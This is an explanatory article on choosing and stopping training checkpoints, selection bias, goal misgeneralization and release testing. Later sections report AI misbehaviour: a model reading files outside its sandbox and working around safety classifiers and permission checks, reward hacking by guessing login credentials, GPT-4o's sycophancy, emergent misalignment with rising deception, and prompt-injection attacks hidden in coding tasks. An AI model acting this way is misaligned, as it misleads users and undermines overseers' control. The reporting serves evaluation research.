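On a flat curve with independent noise, any three consecutive scores have a one in six chance of descending. Over 20 tests, two consecutive declines occur at least once about 97% of the time, and three about 47% of the time. The rule can also miss real declines. If the policy loses 2 points between tests, the measured score falls only about two times in three, and every chance rise restarts the count of declines.

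The last rule postpones the choice until training is over:

1. Train for a fixed budget and save a checkpoint at every test.
2. Keep the checkpoint with the highest score.

If a run always uses its full training budget, noise can't end it early, so the developer sees both early peaks and late jumps. But this takes more compute than stopping early, and noise can still give the wrong checkpoint the highest score.

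### EvalStop, a simulated test of the decline rule

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the consecutive-decline rule in a simulated computing centre with 64 GPUs and 200 training jobs. Of these jobs, 80% used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model. About 60% of the RLHF runs were over-optimised, so their held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the healthy runs, the score rose until the end, apart from noise. The software tested each RLHF run after every 15% of its planned training and stopped it after two consecutive declines. It had no access to the labels showing which runs were over-optimised.

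In the table, precision is the share of stopped runs that were over-optimised, and recall is the share of over-optimised runs that the rule stopped. The loss-plateau rule stops a run when its training loss (the quantity the learning algorithm minimises) improves by less than 2% over three checkpoints. It does not use held-out scores.

| Rule | Precision | Recall | Planned compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
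| Two consecutive declines | 98.3% | 99.3% | 9.9% |
| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 3.2% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 50% | 57.1% | 100% | 46.5% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 31.7% |

The fixed-point rules save the most compute, but they stop every RLHF run, including the healthy ones, so their precision equals the share of RLHF runs that were over-optimised. The loss-plateau rule has almost the same precision, so its stops were no better than picking RLHF runs at random. This is because the simulation was designed to have the loss level off at the same point in healthy and over-optimised runs.

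Zhang and colleagues report false-positive rates of 1.5% for the decline rule and 64.5% for the fixed-point rules. Since the fixed-point rules stop all healthy RLHF runs, the 64.5% must be a share of all healthy jobs, including other kinds of training. Among healthy RLHF runs alone, the decline rule's rate would be a little over 2%, which is still low.

The results got worse as the test scores became noisier:

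| Standard deviation of test noise | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 100% | 100% |
| 3 points | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| 5 points | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| 8 points | 85.3% | 77.4% |
| 12 points | 81.1% | 69.6% |

A test with 200 questions falls near the second row, and one with 36 questions near the fourth.

The savings also depended on how often runs were tested. The rule saved 24.1% of planned compute with a test after every 5% of training, but only 0.7% with a test after every 30%, because the run was almost over by the second decline. The number of declines required has to suit the testing frequency. With tests every 15%, requiring three declines cut the number of stopped runs from 93 to 57, and requiring four cut it to two, since few runs had time for four tests after their peak. More frequent testing should also cause more false alarms, because the true change between neighbouring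 scores gets smaller while the noise stays the same. The savings figures don't show this drawback.

The simulation probably overstates how well the rule works, because its healthy runs never level off. Many real runs do, and six independent scores on a flat curve contain two consecutive declines about half the time. Stopping on a flat stretch does little harm if the policy has finished learning, but a lot if a jump in performance is still to come. The simulated noise was also independent from one test to the next. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to replay the rule on real training logs.

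### A good ranking measure can be a bad stopping signal

In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) used the same runs to compare patience with training to the end. They trained small classifiers by supervised learning on 26 datasets and measured how far the chosen checkpoint fell short of the run's best test score. One goal was a high macro-F1, which measures classification quality with equal weight for every class. The table shows the 95th-percentile shortfall, which only one case in 20 exceeded.

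| How they chose the checkpoint | Using validation macro-F1 | Using validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| After training to the end | 17% | 31% |
| With a patience of 20 | 43% | 34% |

Macro-F1 was better for ranking the checkpoints of a finished run but worse when it was also used to decide when to stop. One likely reason is that it changes only when a prediction switches class, so it can stay flat while the loss is still falling. Pass rates in reinforcement learning have the same property, so it makes sense to treat stopping and checkpoint selection separately, for example by using a measure that gives partial credit to decide when to stop and pass rate to choose the checkpoint.

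The sizes of these gaps don't carry over to reinforcement learning. A patience of 20 is very short for runs that could last 20,000 passes through the data, and the study included no language models.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of exactly 60%, and the developer tests each one on its own 200 questions. The scores scatter around 60% with a standard error of 3.5 points. The highest of 20 independent, normally distributed values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should read about

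$$60 + 1.87\times 3.46 \approx 66.5\%.$$

The developer loses nothing by choosing this checkpoint, since all the checkpoints are equally good. But a report that the policy reaches 66.5% overstates its performance by 6.5 points. This is the same selection bias that inflates the scores of tuned settings, and the standard error calculated from the winner's 200 questions doesn't account for it. With 2,000 questions per checkpoint, the standard error is 1.1 points and the winner scores about 62%.

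| Checkpoints, all truly at 60% | 36 questions each | 200 | 500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.5% | 64.0% | 62.5% | 61.3% |
| 20 | 75.2% | 66.5% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| 100 | 80.5% | 68.7% | 65.5% | 62.7% |

The bias grows slowly with the number of checkpoints and falls with the square root of the number of questions. A developer who picks the best checkpoint from five runs with 20 checkpoints each should use the row for 100.

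Larger tests also lead to better choices when the checkpoints really differ. Suppose their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 200 questions, the measured scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+3.46^2} = 4$ points, and the winner scores about 7.5 points above the average checkpoint. Only a quarter of that lead ($2^2/4^2$) is real, so the winner is about 1.9 points better than average. It would be about 3.3 points better with 2,000 questions and 3.7 points better with a perfect test.

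Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured selection bias in 75 supervised training runs of language models. For each run, they randomly split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint on both halves. Averaged over 200 splits per run, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it but by only 0.05 points on the other half, so almost all of the apparent gain was selection bias. These runs did not use reinforcement learning, but the same bias arises whenever someone picks the highest of several noisy scores.

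Verma initially chose checkpoints for a reinforcement-learning search agent using about 36 questions per dataset. The leading checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 41.7% on a second dataset. On 500 questions from each dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighbouring checkpoints swapped ranks. With 36 questions, the difference between 66.7% and 55.6% is four answers.

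Two larger, separate evaluations of that model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Even if each had used only 500 questions in total, the gap would be almost three times the standard error of the difference. Verma lists possible causes, including different question files, answer-reading code and search indexes, but leaves the conflict unresolved. Using more questions reduces random error, but it can't correct for differences in what the two tests measure.

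### Testing every checkpoint on the same questions

Most developers reuse one set of questions for all checkpoints. A set that happens to be easy then raises every score, which matters less for the ranking. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected bias of the winner among 20 becomes

$$1.87\times\mathrm{SE}\times\sqrt{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose that for any two checkpoints, exactly one is correct on 24 of the 200 questions. At 60% accuracy, this gives a correlation of 0.75, which halves the bias. The top checkpoint would score about 63.2% on average instead of 66.5%.

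Using the same questions for every checkpoint also reduces the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints from 4.9 points to 2.4. This helps the patience and decline rules, which compare scores with one another, but not the target rule, because an easy set of questions can lift every checkpoint over the target. In this example, the choice of questions typically shifts all the scores together by 3 points, and comparing checkpoints can't reveal that shift.

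Verma recommends 500 questions for choosing a checkpoint because the 95% margin for a score near 50% is then 4.4 points, compared with 16.3 points for 36 questions. Those margins apply to a single score. The margin for the difference between two checkpoints, each tested on a separate set of 500 questions, is 6.2 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance. If both are tested on the same 500 questions and their results differ on 12% of them, the margin is about 3 points, and 500 questions would be enough to detect a 5-point gap.

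### When neighbouring checkpoints behave differently

The differences between neighbouring scores discussed so far come mostly from the evaluation, but in simulated control a single update can also change the policy drastically. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies trained with PPO, SAC and TD3. They applied 1,000 different single updates to each policy, restarting from its original weights each time, and measured the return after each update. The simulator and the policies were deterministic and every episode began in the same state, so the spread in returns was not evaluation noise.

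Policies with the same average return often had very different spreads in return. For many of them, up to roughly 10% of updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. The failing policies usually moved like the successful ones and collected reward at the same rate until one misstep. A simulated walker then fell over, which ended the episode, while a HalfCheetah robot got stuck in a position that earned almost no reward.

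If one update in ten produces a bad policy, a developer who deploys the last checkpoint without testing it has a 10% chance of deploying a bad one, even if the smoothed curve looks excellent. Testing the checkpoint would reveal that failure, but not whether one more update would make a good checkpoint fail. To check this, the developer can make several copies of the checkpoint, apply a different single update to each, and test them all. Rahn and colleagues suggest that fragile policies may also perform badly after small changes in the environment, such as a move from a simulator to a real robot.

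Later work tried to avoid fragile policies during training. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained PPO on four simulated robots with ten seeds each. Their method predicts the whole distribution of future returns and penalises situations in which extreme outcomes are likely. On a two-legged walker, this reduced the standard deviation of returns after a single update from 799 to 196, with a similar final return. On HalfCheetah, the standard deviation rose from 265 to 413, so the penalty does not always help.

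This instability also makes it risky to choose a checkpoint from a smoothed curve. A failed checkpoint between two good ones still has a fairly high smoothed score, so the developer should test the chosen checkpoint separately.

### Averaging the weights

Instead of choosing one checkpoint, a developer can average the weights of several. With weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m$ from $m$ checkpoints, the new policy has weights

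$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta_i.$$

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints is meant to cancel out the random movements of individual updates. The result is a new policy, so its score may be far from the average of the original checkpoints' scores.

Rahn and colleagues provide some evidence on when this could work. They took pairs of TD3 policies with similar returns and moved the weights in a straight line from one to the other, testing the policies along the way. The return typically stayed up when both policies came from the same run, but often dropped steeply when they came from different runs.

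One likely reason is that separate runs store the same skill in different places. Suppose one network's first neuron detects a lean to the left and its second a lean to the right, while another network has these reversed. Both networks can balance, but if they are averaged, each neuron responds to a mixture of the two leans, and the policy may no longer distinguish them. Averaging checkpoints is therefore more promising within a run than between runs. Even within a run, a developer should leave out checkpoints saved after over-optimisation began, since these could bring the unwanted behaviour into the average.

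### Choosing from the training logs

Testing every checkpoint of a language model takes time and needs suitable held-out questions. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, tried to choose from data that training has already produced. Their method scores each checkpoint as follows:

1. Collect the questions from the training steps just before the checkpoint, 100 steps in the main experiments.
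2. Calculate the model's uncertainty about each of its eight answers to a question, and average the eight values. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the uncertainty is $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t$.
3. Keep the few per cent of questions with the highest uncertainty.
4. Average the training rewards on those questions.

The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the highest average. The idea is that the questions the model finds hardest distinguish good checkpoints from mediocre ones much better than easy questions do.

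Nguyen and colleagues tested this method on three models of up to about a billion parameters, three training sets and four mathematics tests. They used three seeds, with ten checkpoints per run. The method was best or tied for best in 20 of the 36 combinations of model, training set and test, more often than choosing by ordinary training reward, choosing by reward on validation questions, or taking the last checkpoint.

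The evidence is weaker than that count suggests. The researchers used MATH-500 to choose what share of questions to keep, and it was also one of the four tests. On the high-school competition test where the method gained most, one more right answer adds at least 2 points. In one comparison on that test, the method averaged 55.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points between seeds, while the last checkpoint averaged 54.2%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

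The score is also noisy. Each step used eight questions, so 100 steps supply 800, and keeping the hardest 3% leaves 24. The hardest questions also differ from one checkpoint to the next, so the checkpoints are not compared on a shared test. Because the method relies on training reward, a policy that has learned to exploit the reward can score well. The method is most useful for narrowing down the candidates when testing them all is impractical.

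### Keeping the last checkpoint

A developer who decides in advance to keep the last checkpoint avoids selection bias and needs no selection set. In stable training, this can work about as well as choosing among checkpoints. Chang and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose checkpoints in 60 runs on mathematics. Increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 310 raised the accuracy of the chosen checkpoint by 0.32 points. With the larger set, the chosen checkpoint beat the last one by only 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Checkpoints chosen by validation loss scored 0.70 points below the last checkpoint.

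Those supervised runs lasted at most 756 steps. Reinforcement-learning runs can collapse or over-optimise late, as the previous section described, and the last checkpoint then includes all of the damage. Rahn and colleagues also advise against simply deploying the final policy, because of the instability between updates.

Repeated training can also continue past its best result without reinforcement learning. In *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), AI agents collected training data for language models over five rounds and received feedback from one set of tests after each round. In seven of nine combinations of agent and model, an earlier round scored higher on those tests than the last. The researchers then scored the models on separate tests that the agents never saw. The table shows averages over five subjects and three seeds for one combination, Claude Code running Claude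 Opus 5 to improve a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Model | Average score on the separate tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2% |
| Last round | 44.5% |
| Best round on the feedback tests | 46.9% |
| Best round for each subject separately | 48.0% |

The last round was slightly worse than no training, while choosing by the feedback tests kept a small gain. The bottom row takes each subject's highest score on the final tests, which adds selection bias. It combines scores from different rounds, so it does not describe any single model that a user could run. Wang and colleagues label it as not deployable, but a reader who sees only the best score for each subject could easily mistake it for one checkpoint's performance.

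### Select on one set, confirm on another

A checkpoint's score can change when it is tested on examples that weren't used to choose it. In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) used GRPO to train a model to write drawing code that reproduces an image. They chose the checkpoint from step 100 using 150 development examples, fixed that choice, and then tested the checkpoint on 945 other examples. Its code ran successfully for 96.7% of the development examples and 92.7% of the new ones.

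Selection bias may explain some of the 4-point drop, although chance differences between the two sets could also explain much of it. The drop affects the comparison with ordinary GRPO, which reached 88.25% on the 945 examples after the same amount of additional training. The new method leads by 4.5 points on those examples, but using its development score instead would have given a lead of 8.5 points.

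A selection set made of new questions can still share a flaw with the training reward. *PragReST* (2026) trains a model to understand implied meaning. It tests a checkpoint from every update on the same set of questions, excludes any question that appeared in training, and doesn't use the final benchmarks to choose a checkpoint. But the same automatic judge marks the selection questions and supplies the training reward. If the model learned to exploit that judge, its selection score would rise too. The final benchmarks can check for this if their scoring doesn't share the judge's weaknesses.

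A full procedure could look like this:

1. Before training, write down the metric, the stopping rule and the selection rule, including what to do about near-ties. If several abilities matter, set a weight or a minimum score for each.
2. Set aside two groups of tasks, one for selection and one for confirmation. Remove anything that overlaps with the training data, and keep the confirmation tasks out of every earlier decision, including the choice of settings.
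3. Test all checkpoints on the same selection tasks, with the same software and answer checker. To save computing time, start small. Testing 20 checkpoints on 200 questions and the best four on another 1,800 takes 11,200 answers, while testing all 20 on 2,000 takes 40,000.
4. Choose one checkpoint by the rule and fix the choice. Averaged weights count as another candidate and go through the same selection test.
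5. Test the chosen checkpoint once on the confirmation tasks, and use that score for the deployment decision. With 2,000 questions and a score of 60%, the 95% interval is 57.9% to 62.1%, which would not quite establish that the policy meets a requirement of 58%.
6. If the checkpoint fails, confirm any replacement on new tasks. Trying the runner-up on the old ones would turn the confirmation set into a second selection set.
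7. Report every checkpoint considered, including those from abandoned runs, with its selection score and the number of questions. Give the confirmation score separately and state that it applies to this checkpoint, not to the recipe.

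## What a curve leaves open about behaviour after deployment

Users of a deployed system deal with only one checkpoint. A developer could therefore argue that repeated runs waste compute, because once the chosen checkpoint has passed its tests, it doesn't matter how well other runs of the recipe would have done.

This is correct if the policy will stay fixed and the tests match its intended use. The rocket policy that Chowdhury and Joshi tested over 100,000 episodes nearly meets both conditions for someone who only wants to fly it in the same simulator. Direct testing gives that person information that retraining can't. Nearly all the failed touchdowns missed the pad, and the worst fifth of the weather range made up 17% of the episodes but 60% of all failures. In the strongest winds, the policy landed successfully 68% of the time.

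The result still depends on the definition of success and on the test conditions. The definition had no limit on tilt, and at least 5% of the successful landings tilted by more than 10 degrees. If a real rocket would topple at that angle, the true success rate is at most about 92%. Chowdhury and Joshi also chose the ranges for wind, sensor noise and engine response without calibrating them against a vehicle. Nobody has yet tested the checkpoint on a physical rocket, and the two recommend a more realistic simulator and tests with real hardware as next steps.

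### Decisions that involve more than one checkpoint

Many deployed systems change after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. Each update involved new training and so produced a checkpoint that earlier tests had not covered.

Variation between runs also matters when a developer chooses a recipe for a larger project. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) compares three recipes for correcting the actions of a pretrained robot policy, which succeeds 23% of the time without corrections. The table shows success rates after about 121,000 updates.

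| Recipe | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First soft-penalty recipe | 49.9% | 50.8% | 61.3% |
| Second soft-penalty recipe | 59.7% | 58.1% | 60.3% |
| Bounded recipe | 46.8% | 34.8% | 46.4% |

Both soft-penalty recipes beat the bounded one with every seed, which is fairly good evidence for preferring them. Choosing between the two soft-penalty recipes is harder. A team that had trained only seed 0 would see one lead by almost 10 points, but with seed 2 the other was slightly ahead. The main runs continued to about 481,000 updates, so a choice made at this stage would commit the team to roughly three times as much training as it had already done.

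Safety claims about a training method need repeated runs too. In emergent misalignment, a language model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated areas. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that only 2 of 12 open models showed this consistently across seeds. Someone who trained one of the other ten models once could easily misjudge whether the method is safe. The misbehaviour also appeared late, when the model had nearly finished learning the main task, so a curve of main-task performance would have looked almost flat by then.

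*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers 104 combinations of model and training data, with one seed for each. The paper acknowledges that its error estimates leave out variation between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain a pattern that appears in most of the models, such as the rise in deception, but it could explain a difference between two particular combinations.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

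Two checkpoints with the same test score may behave differently in use if the tests miss conditions that the policy will encounter there. The classic account is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which calls a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Developers can't distinguish these models by test score, so which one they get depends on chance.

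"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" tests 50 image classifiers, trained identically except for their random seeds, on ordinary photographs and on distorted copies. It does the same with 30 larger models that all started from one pretrained checkpoint.

| Test images | Smaller model, mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Larger model, mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
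|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |

If the scores of the 50 smaller models are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst would typically be half a point apart on ordinary photographs and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor guide to accuracy on distorted ones, so choosing the model that scored highest on ordinary photographs would have done little to find one that classifies pixelated ones accurately.

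In a medical example, D'Amour and colleagues tested ten models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Accuracy varied more between the models on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. They had only 287 images from the new camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, but found that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave probabilities that were similarly reliable on all four familiar cameras but clearly differed in reliability on the new one. A hospital that tested both models only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

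These experiments used supervised learning. Also, the spread between runs doesn't always grow under new conditions. In the three-seed runs of Yu and colleagues, the standard deviation was at most 1 point on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. The robot policies varied much more. In scenes not covered in training, one run of the bounded recipe succeeded 19.8% of the time and another 39.6%, compared with 24.3% for the uncorrected policy.

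*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports evaluation success from about 26% to 67% across runs that differed only in their random seed. Two of those runs had the same success rate late in training, 48%, but reached 64% and 39% in evaluation. Late training success still partly predicted evaluation success. Across 16 of the runs, the correlation between them was about 0.5, so late training success accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in evaluation success.

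### Policies that learn a different goal

A policy can also remain skilful in new conditions while pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In one, an agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

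The reward curve could not have revealed this. "Reach the coin" and "run to the right" produce the same actions in every training level, so they earn the same reward, and the reward does not steer training towards either. A score on held-out levels of the same kind would not have revealed it either.

Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour, but the training curve would have been little use for checking this. An agent that ran past the coin in all of those levels would lose at most 2% of the reward, or 0.2 points out of 10, which is easy to miss on a noisy plot. The difference is large within those levels, so a developer who suspects that an agent has learned the wrong goal should plot them separately.

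*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment and finds that less variety in coin placement can be enough. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere in the level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares several training methods. In two of its three environments, every method earned a high return on levels where the intended goal and its stand-in coincide, so only levels where they differ showed which methods had worked.

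More seeds would not have exposed the CoinRun problem, because Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several seeds. In other cases, the behaviour depends on the seed. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the seed. They then had each agent choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others the gem, although most moved through the maze efficiently.

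The likely reason is that screens make yellow by combining red and green light, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either colour channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red channel can't see a green line, so it goes to the gem. Most agents chose the gem over a red line, so testing only with red lines would have suggested that the seed hardly matters.

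Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found exactly one that was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one agent in 512 behaves this way, three training runs have only a 0.6% chance of including one. The researchers searched many preferences for oddities, so they were likely to find some unusual agent, and the rate of this particular oddity is very uncertain.

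Behaviour after deployment can also depend on earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach one object, then trained many of them further to reach another. When tested with pairs of objects, agents that had been through both stages still tended to seek features of the first object, such as its shape. A curve from the second stage would not reveal this, because it shows only how well the agent reaches the second object. Brown and Young trained one agent for each sequence of goals, so the seed might explain a difference between two particular agents, but it is less likely to explain a pattern across about 100.

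Training runs can also differ in when a behaviour appears. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), runs of the same model began to misbehave at different times during reinforcement learning. If two runs were stopped at the same step, one could therefore be misbehaving while the other was not, and the average curve would hide the difference.

### Rare failures

Rare failures can be hard to see on a training curve. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 10 in every episode, while another earns 10 in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and crashes in the remaining one, for a reward of −90. Their true averages are 10 and 9.9. If the training software plots averages over 100 episodes, about 90% of the second policy's averages will contain no crash and look identical to the first policy's. Even when a crash appears, smoothing can make it look like a small dip.

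Rare failures therefore have to be counted. The earlier upper bound on the failure rate of training runs, roughly $3/n$ after $n$ successes in a row, also applies to test episodes of a single policy.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

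The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a developer writes 50 scenarios and tests 20 rewordings of each. If the model always treats the rewordings of a scenario alike, the 1,000 trials count as only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 5.8%.

A second rocket study, *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (2026), shows how precise a large test can be. Its policy failed in 20 of 100,000 simulated episodes, a success rate of 99.98%. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 0.012% to 0.031%, or 120 to 310 failures per million landing attempts. The paper reports the success rate as 0.99980 ± 0.01414, but 0.01414 is the standard deviation of individual episode outcomes. The standard error of the success rate is about 300 times smaller. As with the first rocket, the interval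 applies to one policy in one simulator.

Developers can find some rare failures faster by testing the conditions that cause them, but only if somebody has thought of those conditions. In Chowdhury and Joshi's results, 1,000 episodes from the full range of weather would contain about 33 failures on average, while 1,000 from the worst fifth would contain about 119. The developer then has to weight each result by how often that weather occurs, or the estimate of the overall failure rate will be far too high.

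Even a tiny failure rate matters when a model has very many users. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If each had one conversation a week and one in 10,000 went badly wrong, there would be 50,000 such failures every week. A test with 1,000 conversations would miss the problem about 90% of the time.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

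OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update shows that a checkpoint can do well in extensive tests and still be unfit for release. The update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably favoured agreeable answers.

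Before release, the new model did well in most offline evaluations, and a live comparison with a small share of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off but did not specifically report sycophancy, which none of the release evaluations measured. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

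More seeds would probably not have prevented the mistake. If every run had learned to flatter users, every run would have passed the same evaluations. The live comparison was also a weak check on the new reward, because both relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to flatter users would tend to do well on both. A measure of sycophancy that didn't depend on user approval would have helped more, as would a rule set in advance for what to do when testers and metrics disagree. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

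### Testing several snapshots

Some developers test a model repeatedly during training as well as at the end. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company generally tests several checkpoints for dangerous capabilities, then judges the risk from the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. It also tested for misaligned behaviour throughout the later stages of training.

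Testing successive snapshots can help show whether a behaviour is spreading, which a single test can't. If a harmful behaviour appeared in 1% of tests at three successive snapshots, the release candidate's 1% rate is probably stable. If the sequence was 0%, 0.2% and 1%, the behaviour may still be spreading, and a little more training could make it much worse.

Snapshots can also show whether a problem comes only from the last few updates. An outside tester found isolated cases in which the model read files outside the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in. Both the final snapshot and near-final ones did this, so the last updates can't be the only cause. But snapshots of one run share most of their training history, so comparing them doesn't show how much independent runs would differ.

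Frequent testing can still miss problems. Anthropic says that outside evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught the file-reading problem. It also says its automated audit had thin coverage of very long tasks and of settings with several AI agents. During training, some computer-use tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, so a successful guess would have looked like progress on a reward curve. Related cheating appeared in held-out tasks. Anthropic found this by investigating the training environments.

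Even a thorough test of the final snapshot covers only part of the system users deal with. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 passes some requests to an older model. In one test of Fable 5.1, attacks that hid malicious instructions in coding tasks succeeded 9.3% of the time. The older model had answered 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the software selected which requests to pass on, but a test of the new weights alone would have missed nearly all the successful attacks. An additional safeguard that checks incoming material for hidden instructions cut the overall success rate to 2.1%.

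### Staged release, live comparison and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small group, watches for problems and then expands access. Anthropic monitors internal use as an early stage of this process, and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. An ordinary test with a few thousand prompts could easily have missed behaviour that rare.

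A live comparison, or A/B test, assigns users at random to the old or new version and compares the results. Random assignment tends to average out other differences between the groups. The main advantage over a held-out test is that the requests come from real users, including ones that no developer would have written.

Tests on small groups can detect only large effects. Suppose 0.10% of users of the old version report a serious problem, and the new version raises this to 0.12%. With the usual 5% significance threshold and 80% power, detecting the increase takes about 430,000 users in each group. Among 500 million users, the same increase would affect 100,000 more people.

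Even in a test with enough users, ratings and usage can rise because people enjoy answers that are bad for them, and a few days of testing can't show harms that build up over months. Opt-in trials, which OpenAI said it might add, can give detailed feedback that aggregate figures leave out, but volunteers may use the product differently from everyone else.

Rollback limits the damage when these checks fail. OpenAI began the GPT-4o release on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and completed it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. A developer can roll back quickly only if it has kept the old checkpoint, with its software and instructions, and has someone watching who can order the change.

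Restoring an old checkpoint can't undo what users have already done on bad advice, or repair a rocket that missed its landing pad. For physical systems, the early stages therefore have to limit the possible damage directly, for example through hardware tests on the ground and short flights in calm weather, with a conventional controller ready to take over.
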